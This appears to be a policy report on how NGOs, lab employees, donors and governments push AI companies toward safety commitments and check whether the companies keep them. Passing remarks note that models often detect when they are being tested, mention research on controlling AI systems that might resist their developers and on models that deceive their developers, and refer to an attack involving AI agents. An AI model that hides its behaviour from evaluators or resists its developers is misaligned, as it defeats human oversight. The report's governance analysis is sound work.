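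In February 2026 Anthropic, the first company to adopt the idea, rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version keeps the part about publishing and relies on public safety roadmaps and risk reports. This is the outcome we would expect from the invented numbers above.

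Critics had expected something like this. In October 2023 Siméon Campos, who founded the French NGO SaferAI, called the policies "risk management done wrong" because they were vague about how much risk was acceptable and let companies present continued scaling as responsible. Earlier that month Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had called them "pauses done right", arguing that labs might accept a pause with clear conditions for starting and ending it. Hubinger was right that labs would sign, but he seems to have been too optimistic that they would stay committed as the conditions for a pause came closer, at least without a law or a similar promise from their competitors.

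Even so, METR's work was not necessarily wasted. Without scaling policies, legislators would have had no working examples to turn into law. Because Anthropic's earlier promise was in writing, the public could compare it with the new one in February 2026 and see exactly what the company had withdrawn.

### Staff as recruiters

Employees can get a company to accept limits on its work when outsiders can't. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons. It dropped that rule in February 2025, which suggests a promise won by staff lasts only while staff care about it and have some bargaining power.

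Employees can also use this power against restraint. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had a legal duty to put its mission before profit, dismissed Altman. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The employees had various reasons, including loyalty and a pending share sale, but the episode is a reason not to assume that lab employees as a group will take the cautious side.

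More than 1,100 people had signed *Pacing the Frontier* by its launch in July 2026, and the companies then endorsed it. Managers may endorse such a letter because their staff persuaded them or because it asks for something they already wanted. A company gives up little by agreeing that the whole industry should be more careful, so a later decision that applies only to that company is better evidence that staff persuaded management.

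On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the labs, companies would coordinate the pace of development, and governments would cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for anyone else. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that his company would do the same.

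The executives had adopted the employees' vocabulary, but it is less clear whether the letter caused the pledges, because the Hugging Face attack and the uproar over Jacob Coxon's resignation also came before them. The employees probably made it easier for Amodei to go first, since he could expect his staff to approve.

NGOs can support employees without telling them what to think, by publishing research that staff share with colleagues or by finding lawyers for people who want to speak out. In June 2024, 13 current and former AI lab employees asked for a right to warn the public about risks, and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig represented them for free. OpenAI had just released former employees from agreements not to criticise it, after journalists reported that people who refused to sign could lose their shares.

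### What an embedded evaluator could see

Outside evaluators usually get a model for a limited time shortly before release. When ARC Evals tested GPT-4, it had no access to the final version and could not retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities. An evaluator inside the company could follow a model through training, see how staff use it before release and find out whether managers overruled a warning. This access matters more now that models often detect when someone is testing them.

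Bank regulators have tried the arrangement for decades, with mixed results. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners at the largest American banks, and after the 2008 financial crisis it asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to find out what had gone wrong. His 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and avoided conflict. Capture occurs when people who are supposed to check a company come to share its point of view, often without any bribe or threat. One employee told Beim he had seen it set in within three weeks. Examiners who spend every day at a bank depend on its staff for information and companionship.

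The Fed's examiners at least had a public employer and legal powers. An evaluator at a lab may have neither, so their independence depends largely on who pays them, who can end the arrangement, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. If the company decides all three, the evaluator is closer to a consultant than an examiner. Rotating evaluators between labs would help prevent capture and let them compare practices, although labs would worry about their secrets leaking.

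### The Paris Call

The French government recruited companies for the Paris Call, starting months before the November meeting. According to ABC Color, that meeting continued contacts from the G7 summit in Évian, where leaders had lunch with more than a dozen AI executives on 17 June. KSAT names guests from eight of the ten companies later on the Canadian list of signatories. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Alexandr Wang of Meta also attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign in November. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, said the consensus among the June guests was "we need something".

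The signatories turned this into the Paris Call's three commitments on evaluation, responsibility and incident reports. They are to base the evaluation framework on the work of an existing international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, and to publish results in a standard format. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* points out that this would make models easier to compare and improve on the cryptic warnings companies often give about their own products.

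Developers are also to strengthen their internal oversight. On international cooperation, the signatories agreed only to study a special mechanism. That is less than the "technology stability" board to regulate AI that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had discussed with other leaders before the UN meeting in September, according to Karadeglija. Besides safety, the signatories want advanced AI to be "widely available to all", as they state in the opening line of Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

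Executives from seven companies took part in the meeting, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The Canadian list has ten signatories: those four, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia. At least three companies therefore seem to have signed without sending an executive. Synthesia makes AI videos and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models, so a promise about frontier models restrains them much less than it restrains OpenAI.

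The Canadian list of states includes Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. According to Libnanews (2026), the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could monitor models in different ways, and Andy Burnham offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. Shortly before the meeting, Carney announced that his government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, another signatory, so Canada will help judge the risks of a company it partly finances.

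The United States and China did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. xAI is also missing from the lists of signatories. None of the three companies is known to have given a reason. Google had signed both the Seoul commitments and the European code of practice, so it has no general objection to voluntary promises. Meta had refused to sign the European code. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questioned how effective the commitments could be without the two leading AI countries.

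Bringing the labs in may have weakened the commitments. Several of the states that joined, including Canada, Finland and Norway, had also signed the leaders' call in September, which asked companies for mandatory testing before release. In Paris, the companies promised more flexible evaluation. There are no public drafts to show whether the labs asked for this, but a text that companies have to sign will tend to contain what they can accept.

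### CeSIA's objection

The French NGO CeSIA complained that the Paris Call has no means of enforcement. Stanciuc noted in the same report that it sets no shared limits on risk. CeSIA's complaint is consistent with its earlier demands. A year earlier, its director, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, was promoting the red lines campaign, whose supporters Pillay (2025), in *The time for AI self-regulation is over*, described as believing that piecemeal self-regulation is not enough.

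Voluntary declarations carry no penalties, and the French announcement of the call also gave no timetable. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the statement but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The lack of limits is the more telling weakness, because companies can accept limits voluntarily and had already done so. At Seoul, each company promised to set its own thresholds and to hold back a model that exceeded them. In Paris, developers promised to be able to shut a model down, but they did not agree on a common point at which they would have to. The Paris Call therefore commits labs to less on limits than the Seoul text did two and a half years earlier. It commits them to more on incident reporting, and a public repository of test results would be new. CeSIA's criticism is fair as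 a description of the text, though the repository could still be useful if companies fill it.

Macron has presented the call as a first step, and told Les Echos that France would promote European regulation and press the Americans and Canadians to do the same. If he succeeds, the call will have prepared companies for a law; otherwise, they will have gained publicity while doing very little in return.

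### The White House accord

On 29 September, six weeks before the Paris Call, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

| | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI |
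| Governments | United States | Six on the Canadian list, nine on the Dutch list |
| What companies promise | Internal controls, a board committee, an external auditor | Disclosure of risks, support for independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports |
| Deadline | End of 2026 for hiring the auditor | None announced |
| Legal penalty | None | None |
| Civil society | No signatories | Took part in the meeting; four signatories on the Canadian list |

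Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts. Google, Meta and xAI accepted Trump's invitation but not Macron's, although both texts are voluntary and Trump's includes an external auditor. The most likely explanation is that the American government has far more power over them. It can restrict their exports, investigate them or give them contracts, and most labs would rather not offend it. This gives an NGO trying to recruit an American lab a reason to look for allies in Washington, even while the administration rejects international rules.

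The accord's main promise is easier to check, because each company either will or won't have hired an auditor by January. But the public may learn more from the Paris Call, because its signatories agreed to publish results, while auditors usually report to the company that pays them.

Civil society had a small part in Paris. Yoshua Bengio and representatives of civil society attended, but no published account shows that they or the four signatory organisations drafted the text or recruited a company. No civil society body signed the White House accord, though a non-profit could still help carry it out if a company chose one as its auditor.

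### Working with the labs or staying outside

SaferAI and CeSIA are French NGOs that worry about the same catastrophic risks, but SaferAI signed the Paris Call and CeSIA criticised it. The Call is a voluntary promise, and SaferAI signed it even though its founder had criticised scaling policies, which are also voluntary, in 2023.

The main argument for working with labs is access. METR could hardly have counted the agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack without OpenAI's records, which protesters could not have obtained. Insiders also learn which demands a company can meet, and can write them in enough detail for an engineer to act on. METR's five questions are a good example, because ARC Evals spent months testing the labs' models before proposing anything.

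Critics reply that even a partner that takes no money from a company has a reason to keep its criticism mild, because the company can end the cooperation whenever it likes. Personal ties can also cast doubt on a partner's independence. When ARC Evals published its proposal, Paul Christiano, the founder of its parent organisation, was also a trustee of the body that was to appoint some of Anthropic's directors. He had no shares in the company, and the tie doesn't show that he favoured it, but he would not pass a strict test of independence.

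A respected partner can also make a company look more careful than it is. The American chemical industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after the Bhopal disaster in India killed thousands of people. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that members were improving their environmental record more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, and some companies may have joined because they needed a better reputation. Voluntary AI commitments could attract companies for the same reason.

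Organisations that stay outside can ask for what they think is necessary, such as a ban, without worrying about being invited back. They may also help the insiders. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the public before and after Just Stop Oil blocked the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, according to *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). The effect was small, and company directors may respond differently from the public, but a lab that faces calls for a ban may also find a scaling policy more attractive.

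McDonald's gave up its foam burger boxes in 1990 under both kinds of pressure. Local campaigners had protested against the boxes since the late 1980s, and some posted them back to the company. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American NGO, then worked with McDonald's on reducing its waste. It took no money from the company and kept the right to publish its own conclusions if the two sides disagreed. The campaigners had made the boxes a problem for McDonald's, and the Fund's staff could show it what to use instead. Switching from foam to paper cost the company very little, however, and a lab that delays a model may fall behind its competitors.

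## Checking whether signatories keep their promises

A company gets good publicity as soon as it signs a safety commitment, but most of the work and expense of keeping that commitment comes later. Someone therefore has to check whether the company does what it promised. No international body has this job for AI, so NGOs do much of it.

Monitoring means collecting and publishing information about what the parties to an agreement do. Verification means proving, through inspection or other direct access, that a party's account of itself is true. Enforcement means penalising a party that breaks the agreement. Different bodies have done each of these for Iran's nuclear programme. Think tanks monitor the sites with satellite photographs. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency have verified Iran's declarations by visiting the sites, measuring nuclear material and sealing equipment.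 In 2006 the agency reported Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions.

An NGO can monitor a company without permission, but to verify the company's claims, it needs the company's consent or a law that compels it to cooperate.

### What makes a promise checkable

A promise is checkable if outsiders can tell whether the signatory kept it. It should name who will act, because a duty on "industry" lets every company wait for the others. It should describe the act clearly enough that two people with the same evidence would agree on whether it happened. It should set a date, because without one a company can always say the work is still under way. The act should also leave a public trace, such as a document.

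At Bletchley, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release, but outsiders couldn't see whether they did. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet provided access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

The table shows scores for one clause from the Seoul commitments of May 2024 and one from the leaders' call of September 2026. A "yes" earns one point and a "partly" earns half a point. The Seoul wording comes from the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

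| | Seoul: publish a safety framework on severe risks | Leaders' call: develop transparent protocols with mandatory testing and independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Named actor | Yes: 16 companies | No: "companies" |
| Specific act | Yes: publishing a framework | Partly: testing before release is clear, "sufficient access" for evaluators is not |
| Date | Yes: by the next summit, in France | No |
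| Public trace | Yes: the framework itself | Partly: protocols must be transparent, but nobody has to publish results |
| Score | 4 | 1 |

The Seoul clause scores well partly because it requires so little. The much more important Seoul promise, to hold back a model whose risks exceed the company's thresholds, scores about 1.5. It names the same companies, but it sets no date, each company chooses its own thresholds, and outsiders can't observe a decision not to build a model. A monitor who counts only what is easy to count may therefore report that companies are keeping their promises when they have merely published documents.

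The leaders could have made their clause checkable by adding a sentence or two that named the labs selling frontier models in their countries and asked each to publish, on the day it releases a model, who tested it and when.

### Two counts of the same deadline

The Seoul companies' frameworks were due by 10 February 2025, when the Paris summit opened. METR and the Midas Project, an American watchdog non-profit, both checked which companies had delivered and reached quite different results.

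METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list from around the time of the deadline, includes 11 companies with a published framework and nine signatories without a full one, a publication rate of 55%. The British government had added signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as late as 7 February. Among the original 16 companies, ten had published, or 63%. Of the other six, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, so METR counted neither. Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute had published nothing that qualified. METR added that listing a document did not mean endorsing it.

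The Midas Project (2025) compared what each of the 16 companies had published with the separate parts of the promise, and gave letter grades. It reported on 19 February that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part, while the other six had. Six companies got an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B-. Meta and xAI were among the ten, even though both are on METR's list of publishers, xAI with a draft. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague in all the policies, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited many companies with covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

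Most of the original signatories met the deadline by METR's count, but most missed it by the stricter count. The stricter count is closer to what the companies promised, since the Seoul commitments include explaining how they chose their thresholds and giving examples of intolerable risk. METR's count is easier for others to repeat, because people can agree more easily on whether a document exists than on whether it is vague.

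Neither count settles how to judge a policy that lets the company opt out. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, for example, said that the company's adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company had published a framework on time, but if it later ignores the framework, a monitor may not be able to call that a breach.

### The AI Safety Index and a stricter rating

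The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades companies on much more than their Seoul promises. The Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* covers nine companies, using 37 indicators across six domains. FLI gathers evidence from public documents and a survey of the companies, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in each domain. Recent panels have included Stuart Russell. The grades use the American scale, on which a B is worth 3.0, a C 2.0 and an F zero.

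| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
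| Mistral AI | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI dropped to a C but is only 0.02 short of a C+, and Anthropic is 0.04 short of a B-. The low marks for existential safety are more informative, since even the best-rated companies got a D+ in that category.

According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments. The overall grades barely reflect this. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it still has the C+ it had the winter before. Alibaba and DeepSeek got poor grades, but they never signed the Seoul commitments and so had none to break. Mistral did sign, and 17 months after the deadline it got an F for safety frameworks.

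A rating of safety frameworks alone is harsher. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the frameworks of twelve companies against criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The median score is about 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across all twelve would score 54%, so none of them can have scored higher. Even 54% would be a failing mark in most American schools, yet FLI's panel gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework and OpenAI a C+.

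Most of the gap probably comes from the method, though the dates also differ by seven months and the two scales don't convert neatly. Companies scored against a fixed list of criteria lose marks for everything the whole industry has failed to do, whereas experts giving letter grades are likely to compare companies with each other. FLI also considers evidence beyond the framework. An evidence sheet for the previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), notes that Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how to look for new kinds of risk before release, but also mentions the company's adversarial testing and its rewards for people who find flaws, which could help.

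FLI's index is more useful for choosing between companies, but the stricter study is better for judging their promises because it found that many were too vague to verify. FLI also campaigns against much of what these companies are trying to build, which is relevant when weighing its index.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a report would follow with the production version. By then, as TIME pointed out, Google had opened the model to all its free users. Six days later Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called the omission an apparent violation of promises Google had made to governments.

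The first report, on 16 April, was short and mentioned no outside testers. A 17-page update on 28 April gave results for dangerous capabilities such as hacking and said that "third-party external testers" had taken part, without naming them.

The campaign group PauseAI took up the case in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, which relies on two paragraphs of the Seoul text. Paragraph I says companies will assess risks before deploying a model and consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". PauseAI thinks Google broke the spirit of this paragraph by reporting three weeks late. Paragraph VIII says companies will explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders are involved in assessing risks. PauseAI calls Google's conduct an explicit violation of this paragraph, because Google wouldn't say whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, even when reporters asked.

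PauseAI called a protest for 30 June. That summer, a member of Parliament asked in a written question how the government assessed Google's compliance. The minister, Feryal Clark, replied on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and welcomed Google's latest framework, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). She didn't say whether Google had complied. She gave almost the same answer to a question about all the Seoul signatories, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

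On 29 August, 60 parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" in an open letter. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Volunteers had emailed their representatives asking them to sign. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) asks the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timeline for safety reports, and to name who outside the company tested each model and when.

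According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the AI Security Institute. It told TIME that the institute and three firms, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had received Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the institute received it only after the release. Journalists had asked for this information in April and got it five months after the launch.

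Whether Google broke its promise is less clear than either side suggests. The Seoul text sets no deadline for a model's safety report and doesn't define deployment, so it is hard to call the delay a breach. Google's silence about its testers is harder to defend, because although paragraph VII lets companies withhold sensitive commercial information, Google later disclosed the names. Google could still argue that a general explanation, rather than one for each model, is enough to meet paragraph VIII. No one had the authority to decide between these readings, and the British government, which had co-hosted the summit, chose not to do so.

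The complaint may still have had some effect. When Google launched Gemini 3 that November, it said it had given the AI Security Institute early access, and it named outside assessors. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same. The minister refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute may well be verifying some of what the labs say, but the public can't tell from the minister's answer which labs cooperate.

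Other companies also published reports late or not at all. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took with Gemini. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model", and xAI had published none for Grok 4 when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in London. That was a sensible use of a small group's time, but it means the number of complaints against a company is a poor measure of how it compares with others.

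By September 2026, questions in Parliament had extended beyond one company. After the Hugging Face attack, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

### The Landmine Monitor

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines had a similar problem in 1998, because the treaty it had won created no inspectorate. That June, Human Rights Watch, Norwegian People's Aid and three other NGOs set up the Landmine Monitor to track what governments did. It published its first annual report in May 1999, in time for the treaty members' first meeting in Mozambique.

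The work is done by a network of researchers, most of whom cover their own countries. In the early 2000s the network had more than 100 researchers in about 90 countries. They read official documents, question ministries, and collect evidence from hospitals, mine clearers and the press. Editors check their drafts and ask governments for comments. The report records the same information for every country, including those outside the treaty: whether it used, made or stored mines, how much land it cleared, and how many people mines killed or injured.

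The treaty makes this much easier. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, though they can ask for more time to clear it. They must also report their progress to the UN every year, and the Monitor can compare these reports with each other and with its researchers' findings. When Belarus, Greece and Türkiye missed their stockpile deadline on 1 March 2008, nobody could dispute the date. Türkiye finished destroying its stockpile three years later, and Belarus finished nine years later.

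Governments often answer the Monitor's questions. Some correct its figures, and others deny what it reports. In 2013, journalists and human rights researchers gathered evidence for an allegation of the most serious kind, that Yemeni government forces had laid mines near the capital two years earlier. That November, the Yemeni prime minister's office acknowledged a violation of the treaty. The Monitor can't punish anyone, and it describes itself as neither a technical verification system nor a formal inspection regime. It has worked because most treaty members want the others to think well of them.

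### What does not carry over to AI

Promises about AI models are harder for outsiders to check than a ban on landmines. When a landmine injures someone, a local researcher can visit the hospital and look for fragments. But a lab can train a dangerous model and use it inside the company for months without anyone outside knowing. Even when the public can use a model, outside testers usually see only the version with its safeguards on, so they can't tell what it could do without them.

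The Landmine Monitor also has limited access. Its researchers can't count mines in a military warehouse, so they depend mainly on what governments declare about their stockpiles. They can check the use of mines much better, because victims and witnesses can describe what happened. AI incidents sometimes have witnesses too, as the attack on Hugging Face did. But a monitor who has to wait for victims learns about a failure only after it has caused harm, which is a poor way to track risks that could be catastrophic.

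A worldwide network of local researchers would also be less useful, since a handful of companies in a few countries develop most frontier models. Monitors need sources inside those companies more than correspondents in 90 capitals. Employees can be such sources if the law protects them. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could go further and verify what a lab reports, if they get what CNA describes as employee-like access.

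The mine treaty also imposes the same ban on every member, whereas under the Seoul commitments a monitor has to learn a different set of thresholds for each company. Companies can revise those thresholds as long as they explain the change publicly. A yearly report is also slow when a lab may release several models between editions.

AI monitors can still copy the Monitor's routine. After every major release, they could ask each signatory when the public got access to the model, when the safety report appeared, who outside the company tested the model, and whether those testers had access before release. They could publish each company's reply and list the companies that refused to answer. In the Gemini dispute, reporters, campaigners and 60 parliamentarians took five months to get roughly this information about one model.

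## What donors pay for

The people who check whether AI companies keep their promises rely heavily on donors, because governments have offered little money and outsiders would trust the results less if the companies paid for the checks. Donors also pay for much of the research, travel and campaigning that brings governments and labs into a coalition.

### Five uses of money

Donors fund research and expert reports, which give governments facts and proposals to use when a crisis makes them receptive. Experts can write a report in months, but the report usually takes years to lead to anything. Foundations helped fund a group of experts advising the UN Secretary-General on AI, so the group didn't have to wait for member states' contributions, according to *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution* (Harris and Deb, 2024). The group began work in October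 2023. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, which published its first report in July 2026.

Researchers can react much faster if a donor has already paid for a team. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face, and the findings came out about six weeks after the attack. By then, Redwood had spent years studying how to control AI systems that might resist their developers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation's staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

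A donor can also place a specialist in a government office by paying their salary, usually for a year or two. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Coefficient Giving supported under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, has placed fellows in US congressional offices and federal agencies. A fellow can explain a technical report or help draft a bill within weeks of arriving, but the arrangement may create a conflict of interest for the office. The benefit may end with the fellowship, or last for decades if the fellow stays in government. Small foreign ministries probably need this help more than the US government does, but the best-known programmes are American.

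Advertisements can reach millions of voters within weeks of a donor's decision. But people forget them quickly, and a campaign that has to last until a legislature votes is expensive.

Meetings and travel are cheap by comparison. If a trip to the Geneva summit in June 2027 costs $4,000, a donor could bring 100 people from poorer countries for $400,000. That is about a thousandth of the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed to its AI safety work in August 2026 alone. Organisers can arrange a meeting in a few months. The benefit is hard to measure because the relationships participants form may prove useful years later or never.

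New institutions generally cost the most, but they can outlast the donor's interest. A private institution can start quickly. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him set up an institute. The funder also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. An institution that belongs to governments needs their consent first, and may take more than a decade to open.

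### Who gives, and how much

Announcements about philanthropy often mix up pledges, commitments and payments. A pledge is the amount a donor intends to give. A commitment is an approved grant to a particular recipient, which the donor may pay over several years. A payment is money the recipient has already received.

Coefficient Giving, the largest donor to AI safety, publishes its commitments. It gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2024 it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It is giving more partly because many experts now expect very powerful AI sooner, and partly because it expects a wave of new donors and wants organisations to have the staff and plans to use those donors' money well.

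The billion dollars is a poor guide to how much coalitions receive, because the large grants the foundation describes are mostly for research. Coefficient Giving recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington, but it gives no separate figure for international diplomacy. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which tried to recruit states, had raised $70,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommended about $34 million in grants in its main 2025 round. Most of FLI's wealth comes from one gift in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it digital tokens then worth about $665 million. FLI probably got less in dollars, because selling that many tokens would have driven down the price.

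Older American foundations have concentrated on rights, work and democracy. In November 2023, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced in London that ten of them had promised $200 million for AI that protects rights and workers, according to the Partnership on AI. In October 2025, a second group of ten launched Humanity AI with a pledge of $500 million over five years. Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard belong to both groups, so adding the two sums may count some grants twice.

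The MacArthur Foundation says that Humanity AI's members make grants from their own budgets as well as through a pooled fund. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* shows that by May 2026 the pooled fund had awarded $8 million to 12 organisations and reserved $10 million for an open call. The $8 million is less than 2% of the pledge, though the members' own grants also count towards the pledge. Humanity AI lists security among its priorities, but the examples it gives are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, so little of this money is likely to reach work on loss of control.

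Current AI launched at the Paris summit in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and companies, and hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years. It supports open data and AI tools that serve the public, and is more a partnership for building AI than a safety fund.

In 2026 large sums also began to come from people and organisations tied to the labs. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged in March to give away $1 billion within a year (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*). The pledge also covers medical research and jobs. The foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026) reports that the fund has awarded $50 million so far, most of it to 208 community organisations. OpenAI says the foundation also plans to support independent testing of models and stronger industry standards, so an evaluator might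 depend on money from the owner of a lab it tests.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Fortune (2026) cited a Forbes estimate that each has $3.7 billion, which would make the pledge worth about $21 billion. The estimate predates the company's $380 billion valuation in February 2026, so the pledge may now be worth more, but its value depends on the share price. The founders have not said how much will go to AI safety. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, which makes some employees' wealth easier to spend.

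| Donor | Pledged or planned | Committed, awarded or received |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Over $1 billion in 2026 | $351 million committed in 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | No comparable pledge | About $34 million recommended in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | No comparable pledge | Received tokens worth about $665 million in 2021 |
| Ten foundations | $200 million (2023) | No combined total known |
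| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years (2025) | $8 million from the pooled fund by May 2026 |
| Current AI | $2.5 billion target over five years (2025) | $400 million in initial backing |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion within a year (2026) | $50 million through one fund |
| Anthropic's co-founders | 80% of their wealth (2026) | No combined total known |

Funding for work on catastrophic risk is very concentrated. Coefficient Giving's commitments for 2025 make up 72% of the combined total for itself, Humanity AI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, assuming Humanity AI's members spend their pledge evenly, at $100 million a year. This comparison leaves out FLI and many smaller donors, but it also counts Humanity AI's grants for education and the arts, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

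The concentration has probably increased since then. Harris and Deb estimated that American private foundations gave just over $300 million to all AI programmes between 2018 and 2023, with about a third for governance and policy. Their figure is a minimum, because the database they used has gaps, but Coefficient Giving committed more than their total in a single month of 2026. If Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds about funding the field, many organisations would have to shrink. The field lost another large donor almost overnight in 2022, when the FTX exchange failed. Anthropic's founders would add to the number of donors, but their fortunes all depend on the same company.

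### Warren Buffett's conditional offer

A donor can get more money from governments by promising funds on the condition that they contribute too. The best-documented case comes from nuclear policy. Countries with nuclear power stations need low-enriched uranium, which they can buy abroad or make in their own enrichment plants, but those plants can also make material for bombs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American NGO, proposed a fuel reserve under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A country could buy from the reserve if its supplier cut it off for reasons unrelated to the market, so it would have less incentive to build its own plant.

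The idea of sharing control of nuclear fuel was decades old, but governments had not acted on it. NTI's co-chairman, the former US senator Sam Nunn, took the plan to the investor Warren Buffett, who agreed to provide $50 million. Nunn announced the offer in Vienna in September 2006. NTI required that, within two years, states contribute $100 million or the equivalent in uranium and the IAEA approve the reserve. The agency and its members could decide everything else, including who could use the reserve.

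Things then went as follows, according to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* and the agency:

- December 2007: the United States pledges $50 million. Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union follow.
- March 2009: Kuwait pledges $10 million and takes the states' total past $100 million.
- December 2010: the IAEA's board approves the bank, with 28 votes in favour, six abstentions and one absence.
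- August 2015: Kazakhstan, the only country to have offered a site, signs the agreement to host it.
- October 2019: the first fuel arrives and the bank opens.

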